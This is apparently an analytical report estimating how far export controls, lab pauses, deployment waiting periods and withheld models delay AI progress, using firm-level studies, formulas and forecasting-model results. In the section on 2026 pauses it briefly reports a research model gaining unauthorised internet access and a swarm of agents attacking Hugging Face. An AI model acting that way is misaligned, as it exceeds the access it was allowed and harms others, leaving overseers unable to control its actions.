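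Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also responded, increasing their patents related to those goods by 361%. But the increase was only 0.07 patents per company per year, from a starting rate of about 0.02. The tax records that identify these suppliers begin in 2014, so the study can't separate companies that already made the goods in 2007 from those that started later.

The results depend somewhat on the method. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in R&D spending did not. Granted patents also increased, which makes it less likely that companies were simply copying foreign inventions. A harder problem is that the bureau kept the products with the greatest military value. If Beijing was putting money into those fields for reasons unrelated to the controls, the estimate includes the effect of that money.

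By 2013, the extra research had not fully made up for the lost imports. Affected companies' sales were 3.4% lower and their capital 5.7% lower than they would otherwise have been. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the new patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

### Companies on the Entity List

Studies of a harsher control, the Entity List, give less encouraging results for the restricted side. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, and the bureau refuses licences by default for most of the Chinese companies on it.

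Cao and colleagues compared companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with others in the same sectors that had similar patent records. The listed companies' patents fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. The whole fall came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while the others tended to file more patents than before. Companies with the largest stocks of patents lost less. The listings also affected other Chinese companies. Their patenting rose modestly in fields whose technology the listed companies used, and fell in fields that relied on the listed companies' technology.

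Albertson and colleagues looked at finances instead of patents. Over five years, being on the list reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no clear effect on solvency. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list had enough data. The study leaves out companies that closed or stopped reporting within three years of listing, so it probably understates the damage.

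The fall in revenue is surprising because the list restricts what a company buys, not what it sells. The company may be making worse products or failing to fill its orders, or customers may now see it as risky. An AI developer that loses access to chips could suffer in the first two ways, but customers have less reason to avoid it if the United States has not singled it out.

*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found the opposite effect on innovation. In its data on publicly traded Chinese companies from 2017 to 2022, listing increased both patent applications and R&D. Albertson and colleagues cite four more studies that report similar increases.

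### Why the results differ

| Study | Control | Companies | Trade or size | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 product rule | Importers, 2000–2013 | US imports of controlled goods −89.5%, sales −3.4% | R&D +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Added 2013–2019 | – | Patents −9.9%, weighted by citations −14.0% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 companies, 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%, employment −33% | – |
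| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | Publicly traded, 2017–2022 | – | Patents and R&D up |

The 2007 rule cut companies off from particular inputs but left them free to deal with Americans in other ways. A company that loses 3% of its sales can still afford more research, but doing so is much harder for one that loses more than half its revenue and its American research partners.

The studies also measure different things. A company can shrink while filing more patents, so the financial losses don't contradict the increases in R&D. It can also file more patents that are each worth less, which wouldn't show up in a simple count. The studies also cover different periods, and Chinese companies had far more to learn from routine research in 2007 than in 2019, when the best of them were closer to the frontier of their fields.

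Cao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both studied patents under the same list, so none of this fully explains why they disagree. Publicly traded companies can raise money from shareholders, which may have helped them pay for research after they lost American suppliers. But if whether the effect is positive or negative depends on which listed companies an economist samples, neither result is a safe basis for a forecast about AI.

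### Buying from other countries

A restricted buyer can also adapt by finding a new seller. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, studies monthly exports from 2017 to August 2024 of 32 products that the chip industry uses or makes. It compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled products to China.

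After the controls, American chip exports to China fell by about 21%, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other producers rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion above the earlier annual average. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Taiwan, whose chip industry works closely with American companies, sold China fewer chips and less chipmaking equipment.

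American equipment exports to China did not fall measurably, so much of the increase in other countries' exports may have met new demand rather than replaced American sales. Chinese factories were expanding with state support, and they had reason to stock up before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls. Stockpiling postpones the effect of a control without removing it. The trade data also don't distinguish advanced machines from older ones, so the extra $11.5 billion of equipment may not have replaced the machines that China could no longer get.

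Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production. But most of that production is of older kinds of chips, and they leave open whether the controls held back China's most advanced factories.

### Sharing software

Chinese developers may also have adapted by relying more on software and models that they can copy and run themselves. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted *forks* on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a user makes in order to change it. Around four American policy dates, users associated with China made an extra 143 forks a week for every thousand projects related to language models, and users associated with the United States made an extra 12.

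The study reports this as an association, and there are good reasons not to call it an effect. One of the four dates marks the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chipmaking. Another is 2 December 2024, and DeepSeek released its V3 model later that month, within the five weeks that the study covers. Many Chinese programmers would have copied DeepSeek's code whatever the US government had done. The study compares language-model projects with other software, which controls for general growth in Chinese programming but not for events specific to language models.

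The measure of nationality is crude too. Jin and colleagues assigned every fork made before about six in the evening to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub records times in universal time, so the Chinese group includes forks made during the European working day and the American morning.

They also found that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more papers, relative to American researchers, on saving compute and memory. The comparison uses the number of papers rather than their share of each country's AI research, so some of the rise may come from the faster growth of Chinese AI research as a whole. And Chinese government plans had promoted open software since at least 2015.

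If the controls encouraged openness, they probably shortened China's delay, since laboratories can use each other's methods. But American researchers refer to Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do, so openness could help both countries and leave the lag between them about the same.

### What carries over to AI chips

The study of the 2007 rule is the best evidence that companies do more research when they lose foreign inputs, but it doesn't show how much more capable an AI model will be as a result. A patent count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one, and AI developers often publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

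The 2007 rule pushed some manufacturers into research for the first time, and it is easier to raise spending by half from a low base. Leading AI developers, by contrast, already spend heavily on research, much of which uses the restricted chips. On the other hand, a chip rule doesn't stop Chinese researchers from reading American papers, so the loss of collaborators that explains the World Bank's result should matter less.

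Chip controls have no comparison group like the 18 dropped products. The rules cover every developer in China, and American laboratories make a poor comparison because they may have bought the chips that China didn't get. Chips below the thresholds are also a poor comparison, because the thresholds separate the chips that matter most for AI from those that matter less. The 2007 review at least left out some products that were similar to the ones it kept.

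### When a delay becomes an acceleration

The shortfall formula assumes that a restricted developer does research in the same way as before, only with less compute. To allow for adaptation, let m be the factor by which the control changes how much the developer discovers with a given amount of compute. Then:

shortfall in log effective compute = ln k + g_A(1 − m × k^−α)τ

If m is 1, this is the original formula. The value of m rises above 1 if the developer hires more researchers or chooses its experiments more carefully, and falls below 1 if lost revenue forces it to cut staff. Copying does not count towards m, and can at most remove the algorithmic term. If m is large enough, the whole shortfall becomes negative.

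The firm-level studies suggest some values of m to try. Suppose α is 0.5 and staff account for the other half of research output. If the developer hired 49.1% more researchers, matching the rise in R&D spending after the 2007 rule, m would be 1.22. If it lost a third of its researchers, as companies on the Entity List did, m would be 0.82. The table gives the delay in reaching the level that current growth rates would produce after two years, using the lowest and highest cuts from the purchasing baselines.

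| Response to the control | m | 1.4-fold cut | 3.5-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third fewer researchers | 0.82 | 5.6 months | 11.8 months |
| No change | 1 | 3.5 months | 10.4 months |
| 49.1% more researchers | 1.22 | 0.9 months | 8.7 months |
| Half as much again discovered | 1.5 | 2.4 months sooner | 6.6 months |
| Twice as much discovered | 2 | 8.3 months sooner | 2.8 months |

The delay disappears if the developer discovers 30% more with its remaining compute after the smaller cut, or about 2.4 times as much after the larger one. So the claim that controls speed up Chinese AI is most plausible if they withheld little compute, and becomes much less plausible as the cut gets deeper.

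The effect can also change from a delay to an acceleration. With a 1.4-fold cut and an m of 1.5, the developer is behind for the first eight months because it has fewer chips, then moves ahead as its better methods accumulate. The measured effect therefore depends on when the measurement is taken.

These values of m are guesses about AI based on other industries. They also assume m stays constant, although the easiest savings probably come first.

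### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that improved because of export controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) says DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules, and reorganised its training to work around their slow connections.

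*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of the 30.8 million that Meta used, on better chips, for a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. But V3 came out five months later, and at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, ordinary algorithmic progress would account for a factor of 2.6. The paper also warns that the two models differ in several other ways.

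It is harder to show that scarcity caused the efficiency. A better method gets more out of any amount of compute, so developers with plenty of chips want better methods too. DeepSeek's main design activates only part of the model for each word or fragment of text, and researchers had been using it in language models since 2017. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that a Chinese model's low reported cost or price may reflect engineering, commercial strategy or public support, and that outsiders can't easily separate these factors.

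Scarcity more clearly explains DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow connections. This work mainly recovered performance that the export rule had taken away, and a developer with unrestricted chips would have needed less of it. It reduced the delay but gave DeepSeek no new advantage.

More chips would very probably have helped DeepSeek further. If the controls halved its compute, scarcity would have had to double the efficiency of its methods to make up the loss. Sanderson and colleagues also class DeepSeek's main design as an innovation that brings most of its benefit at large scale, so it would have been more valuable on a bigger cluster. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that most of the past gains they could reconstruct depended on scale. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes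 at the frontier".

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original researchers used. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

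If a laboratory went from 8,000 H100s to eight and still made half as much progress, α would be only 0.1. The fivefold cut in the earlier illustration would then delay the developer by 7 months instead of 12.7. Some delay remains even on this favourable assumption, because the developer has fewer chips to train on.

The true α is probably higher, because Barnett counts only published experiments, which omits failures and much of the later testing at scale, and gives every innovation equal weight. The compute used to develop new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers who were short of compute might have found ways to make the same discoveries with less, which would lower α.

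### The effect on Chinese chipmaking

The argument that controls backfire is stronger for chips than for models. A Chinese lab that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Chinese chipmakers instead, much as importers turned to domestic suppliers after 2007. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues against the controls. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

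A larger market share doesn't necessarily mean more chips, because the share also rises when imports stop. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the government is putting well over $150 billion into semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. AI Frontiers finds that the restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's capacity, so the limits on chip sales may be encouraging China's chip industry while the limits on tools hold it back.

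The purchasing baselines assume that Chinese companies would have made the same 904,000 H100-equivalents without the controls. The lowest estimate of k falls from 1.4 to 1.3 if half of that production exists only because of the controls, and to 1.1 if all of it does. So even on the assumption most favourable to the backfire argument, domestic chips had not cancelled the loss by the end of 2025. If Chinese factories would have produced more with access to the best foreign tools, as Allen believes, k would be higher instead.

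Export controls that slow Chinese AI now could speed it up later if they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Rasser doubts that China will meet Huawei's stated aim of 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, at least for the most advanced chips, but he doesn't think the United States could have kept China dependent indefinitely. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, also expects China to build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. If the controls brought that industry forward from 2036 to 2032, for example, they would delay Chinese AI in the 2020s and might speed it up in the 2030s. Only the delay would affect a capability that arrives in 2028.

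## How much pauses and waiting periods delay AI

A company that pauses its own work keeps its chips, staff and ideas, so it can adapt more easily than a company under export controls. The estimated delays from the 2026 measures are correspondingly short, ranging from two or three days for a six-week training delay to several months for a long, legally required waiting period.

### The pauses of 2026

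In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading labs paused, so there is no evidence from this case about how much a pause would delay AI.

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The two halts total 25 days, so they delayed the company by at most that long unless restarting took extra time. The delay was probably much shorter, because other research could continue. But OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet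 access, and a lasting restriction like that could delay the company more than the halts did.

Anthropic's pause came after its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued publicly for going slower. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. But he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

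In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

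The other measure is a *waiting period*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. (It is also holding back general releases of new frontier models, which mainly affects other developers.)

Outsiders can't check how much delay Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause caused. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, in which case it would have spent the next weeks on *post-training*, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful one, even without a pause. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. But even an honest company may not know when it would otherwise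 have started its next pretraining run. If the run would have started two weeks late anyway, the pause caused only four weeks of delay.

### How a model turns a pause into a later date

The main estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model that predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. Gan used a scenario from the same forecasting group to set a copying rate.

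The model's inputs include a leading developer's staff and its compute for training and experiments. From these it calculates how fast the developer can run experiments. It combines that speed with the developer's *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments worth running:

research effort = rate of experiments × research taste

Research effort improves algorithms, which raises effective compute. More effective compute produces AI that does more of the coding and has better research taste, which increases research effort again. A pause can therefore have a lasting effect even if researchers lose no working time, because it leaves them with weaker AI.

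The forecasters track four milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it can do nearly all white-collar work |
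| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

To predict when the first milestone will arrive, the forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They originally did this by extending the trend in time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, developers' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1, measure how long the remainder takes to double, and extrapolate until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

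How much AI is already speeding up research matters more for estimating the effect of a pause. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which, measured logarithmically, is a speedup of about 1.7 times. Largely because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress.

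The delay is the difference between a model run with the pause and one without it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports medians over a wide range of assumptions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately and measured the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
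|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
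| 60–90-day wait for each model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of results fit together well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of that model's parameters, which governs whether time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move its predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The uplift method avoids that particular problem.

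Subtracting one run from another also removes some of the error, since a mistake about when AI research takes off shifts both dates. Mistakes about how strongly AI speeds up research remain, so a model that overestimates this effect also overestimates the delay from a waiting period.

### Why a wait can cost more than its own length

During a waiting period, researchers keep using the best model that has finished its wait. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without waits, the next four models take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in total.

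If the developer waits two months before using each new model, the first model still takes 12 months. The developer then works for two months with its old model, which completes a sixth of the research for the second, and finishes the rest in five months with the new one. The second model therefore takes 7 months instead of 6. The third takes 4 months and the fourth 2.5, so the fourth arrives after 25.5 months, three months later than it would have without the waits.

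As long as each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts:

delay = n × w × (1 − 1/r)

Here n is the number of waits completed, w is the length of each, and r is how many times faster research goes with a new model than with the one before. In the example r is 2, so each wait causes a delay of half its length, and after the third wait the total delay is longer than a single wait. If new models did not speed up research, r would be 1 and the waits would cause no delay.

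Later milestones in the table are delayed more because more models have gone through a wait by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work than when it first automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that such a rule has its largest effect when AI would otherwise improve itself very quickly. Someone who doubts that AI will do so should therefore expect the rule to cause little delay.

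The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation. He supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations of its models before it could no longer stop them, and that progress would halt completely during a 14-day wait after each, for a total delay of 84 days. He meant this as a generous upper limit, and the formula gives lower figures. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, the six waits delay AI by 28 days, the same as Lifland's four weeks. If each doubles the speed, the delay is 42 days, slightly more than Gould and Bostock's 37.

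Longer waits bring diminishing returns. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day one, but in Gould and Bostock's results it delays superintelligence only 3.4 times as much. One reason is that each extra day reduces research speed by a percentage of what is left. If using models two weeks out of date cuts research speed by 10%, using models 60 days out of date cuts it by about 36%, rather than the 43% you would get by multiplying 10% by 4.3.

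### Why a training pause costs so little

Anthropic's pretraining delay is three times as long as its waiting period, but Lifland's median estimate is that the pretraining delay slows AI by only two or three days. It happens once, whereas the waiting period applies to every new frontier model. Anthropic's researchers also keep working during the delay and can improve existing models through post-training.

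The delayed model will also be better. At the current growth rates Epoch AI estimates, a training run that starts six weeks late can use algorithms about 30% more efficient and 20% more compute. For six weeks the company is behind where it would have been without the delay, but it may then be slightly ahead until the date when it would otherwise have finished its next model.

The company goes without the new model's help for six weeks, or 42 days. By the formula above, it would lose 21 days if the model would have doubled the speed of research. A loss of two or three days implies that the model would have made research only 5% to 8% faster, or that the company makes up most of the lost time afterwards.

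Lifland thinks two or three days is a slight underestimate. One likely reason is that the AI Futures Project's model treats progress as smooth, while a large pretraining run can improve AI in a single jump. If the next model would have been a big advance for research, six weeks without it would cause a longer delay.

The delay also depends on what else the company changes. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, but he gives no figure. Suppose it moved a fifth of its capabilities researchers for six weeks, and staff account for half of research output. Research would then run about 10.6% slower, and the company would lose 4.4 days of algorithmic progress. Compute would keep growing as before, so at Epoch AI's current growth rates the shortfall formula gives an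 extra delay of about 2.6 days. If the researchers stayed in their new jobs for longer, the loss would keep growing.

The same holds for compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, giving safety research more chips delays new capabilities if the chips come from capability research, but not if they come from customers. A company can therefore do much more safety work during a pause without delaying AI.

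### Catching up afterwards

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the resources that build up under a restriction an *overhang*. A company barred from training larger models accumulates unused algorithms. If it has to move chips out of capability research, it can move them back later. After a waiting period, it has a finished model ready to use. In each case, progress speeds up when the restriction ends, and the company may return close to its original path.

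Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves only a small overhang, since the unused model is at most two weeks old. A ban on training leaves a larger overhang. This is one reason *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting a developer train its next model during the wait and restricting only its use of the one it just finished.

Because of overhang, a pause can also delay an early milestone more than a later one. Suppose AI would fully automate AI research in month 12 and surpass top experts in month 18. A three-month pause at the start moves the first milestone to month 15, but the company then uses the algorithms and chips it stored up during the pause to reach the second in month 19. The time between them shrinks from six months to four. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable in that last period, when the risks are greatest and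 researchers have smarter AI to help them.

Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later speedup outweighs the earlier delay. They add that some overhangs never get used, because the limits last or governments ease them gradually. A more immediate danger is that rivals steal the unused algorithms. A company that pauses to improve its security, as Anthropic says it is doing, reduces that risk.

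### When rivals carry on

A pause by the leading company delays the frontier only until the runner-up catches up. If Anthropic's waiting periods delay a capability by four weeks and a rival is one week behind, the world gets that capability one week late.

Amodei calls the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is reasonable as an argument about lag. If Anthropic led by three months and its next model came six weeks late, a rival could temporarily halve the lead and win customers that Anthropic might not get back. The delay can hurt Anthropic a lot even if AI as a whole slows by only a few days. But the closer the companies are, the sooner a rival takes over, so a pause that hurts one company more is also less useful to everyone else.

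A pause by all American companies would leave China as the main rival. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months in the summer of 2026, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A pause would therefore slow Chinese developers too, and on that estimate it could delay the world frontier by up to a year.

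Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about how long the United States could hold its lead. He thinks its real advantage is its AI compute, which is nine times China's and will matter more as AI systems take over research. If he is right, American companies could slow down for a while and still regain the lead later. This reassures people who worry about losing to China, but the slowdown would still delay the frontier only until China overtook the United States.

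### Repetition, imitation and law

A single waiting period delays AI very little. By METR's estimate, AI makes research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If its researchers gave up AI altogether for 14 days, they would lose about six days of progress, and they would lose far less by working with a slightly older model. Lifland got the figures of two and four weeks by assuming that Anthropic repeats the wait for every new model until AI reaches the milestone, but Amodei has promised only an experiment.

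The delay also depends on when the waiting period starts. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, throughout training. If the 14 days begin only when training ends, a company could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research beforehand. annawang proposes requiring developers to file a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, with an auditor and to use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait assume that it covers every small improvement from January 2027. He calls that assumption generous, and a rule with gaps would delay AI less.

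If rivals adopt the same wait, they can't take the lead while Anthropic waits. In the example of the rival one week behind, the world then gets the capability four weeks late instead of one. Amodei expects companies to copy one another's safety practices through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

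In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting effect but doubts the overall strategy is worth it. By trying to lead, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, which would shorten the time the practices are supposed to gain.

There was little sign of imitation by early December 2026. OpenAI had joined the call for a slower pace without committing to concrete measures, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did propose common limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies could manipulate the measure and would keep accumulating better algorithms.

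A law could make every American developer wait. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to lengthen the period substantially, and he wants federal law to leave states free to go further. Gould and Bostock point out that the resulting delay still falls well short of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. A full year of delay would require a wait of nearly six months if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, and a longer one because of the diminishing returns.

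The AI Futures Project has suggested making companies wait until a model is at least nine months old before using it for AI research, and it also favours limiting research compute directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by about a year. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the work. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

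A general pause might cause a much longer delay than any of these models predict. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on rapidly growing investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away for years. wolajacy sees this as a reason not to pause. The argument is plausible for a long, industry-wide pause, but a company that delays one training run while selling its existing models is a poor test of it.

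### Whether these delays are long enough

The AI Futures Project calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and welcomes the practice it would give companies. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei believes stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

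Häggström objects to the wait's conditions as much as its length. Amodei wants the 60–90-day wait to apply to the whole industry, and Anthropic has adopted only the shorter wait on its own. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading the November essay he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h.

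Both critics disagree with Amodei about what would happen if Anthropic stopped alone, and their cases depend little on the exact number of days. Dearnaley illustrates Amodei's side with invented but plausible odds, an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves fast and 60% if a rival does. On those odds, stopping alone doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, unless it leads rivals to stop too or gives the world enough extra time to improve its chances.

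## How much withholding a model delays others

Withholding a finished model delays access to its capabilities for people outside the company. How long they wait depends partly on what rivals release in the meantime. Withholding doesn't change the date the frontier reached those capabilities, because the developer already has them.

### An upper limit on the public's delay

The public gets a withheld capability when the developer releases the model or when another company releases something equivalent, whichever happens first. Let F be the date on which the developer finished the model, R the date on which it eventually released it, and E the date of the first public equivalent. Then:

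public delay ≤ min(R, E) − F

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, but a rival releases an equally good one in April. Withholding delays public access to a model that good by at most three months, because the rival's is available from April. The delay is usually shorter, because few developers would release a model on the day they finish training it. If testing and preparation would have taken a month anyway, withholding caused two months of delay. The delay is zero if an equivalent model was already public when the developer finished.

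This limit is firmer than any estimate for export controls because R and E are real dates, so we don't need a theory of how rivals would have behaved. The only hypothetical date is when the developer would otherwise have released the model, and that can't be earlier than F. The limit's weakness is that it depends on which rival model we count as equivalent. Two models can be equally good at one task and months apart at another, so the limit can differ between abilities.

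### How withholding can delay the frontier

Withholding a model can still delay later capabilities. If the developer uses the model in its own research, its next model arrives about when it would have anyway. If the developer leaves it unused for three months, and the model would have made research 1.5 times as fast, the waiting-period formula implies that the next model would arrive one month later.

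Other companies can't use a withheld model as a research tool or distil it, so they may slow down too. Their slowdown delays the frontier only if one of them would otherwise have taken the lead. The developer also gives up revenue that it could have spent on chips.

The effect on competition may be larger but is harder to measure. Rivals learn from a new model what is possible, which gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts this in his November essay, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A company can avoid some of this effect by keeping a model secret, but not by announcing it and then withholding it.

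### Six cases

The table applies the limit to models that developers or the US government kept from the public. The rival's date doesn't affect the result if it is later than the developer's own release.

| Model | Start of the wait | Developer's release | First public equivalent | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 22 August 2019 | 6 months |
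| First Claude | Spring 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 30 November 2022 | 6 to 9 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 7 February 2023, in Bing | February 2024 | 5 to 6 months |
| Mythos, general abilities | Late February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Unclear | 3.5 months |
| Mythos, finding software flaws | Late February 2026 | 9 June 2026, with safeguards | By 30 April 2026 | 2 months |
| Fable 5, under the licence requirement | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Unclear | 19 days |

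### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the full model. OpenAI had published its previous model in full, so the announcement is a reasonable date to count from.

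Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, shortened the wait to 189 days. They built a model of the same size from OpenAI's published description, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and reported similar scores on most tests. People who could use a weaker model had even less reason to wait, since OpenAI had released a version half the size two days earlier.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did not slow progress at the frontier. OpenAI had explained how the model worked, and in August 2019 Nvidia announced a similar one more than five times as large, almost three months before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2.

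### The first Claude and GPT-4

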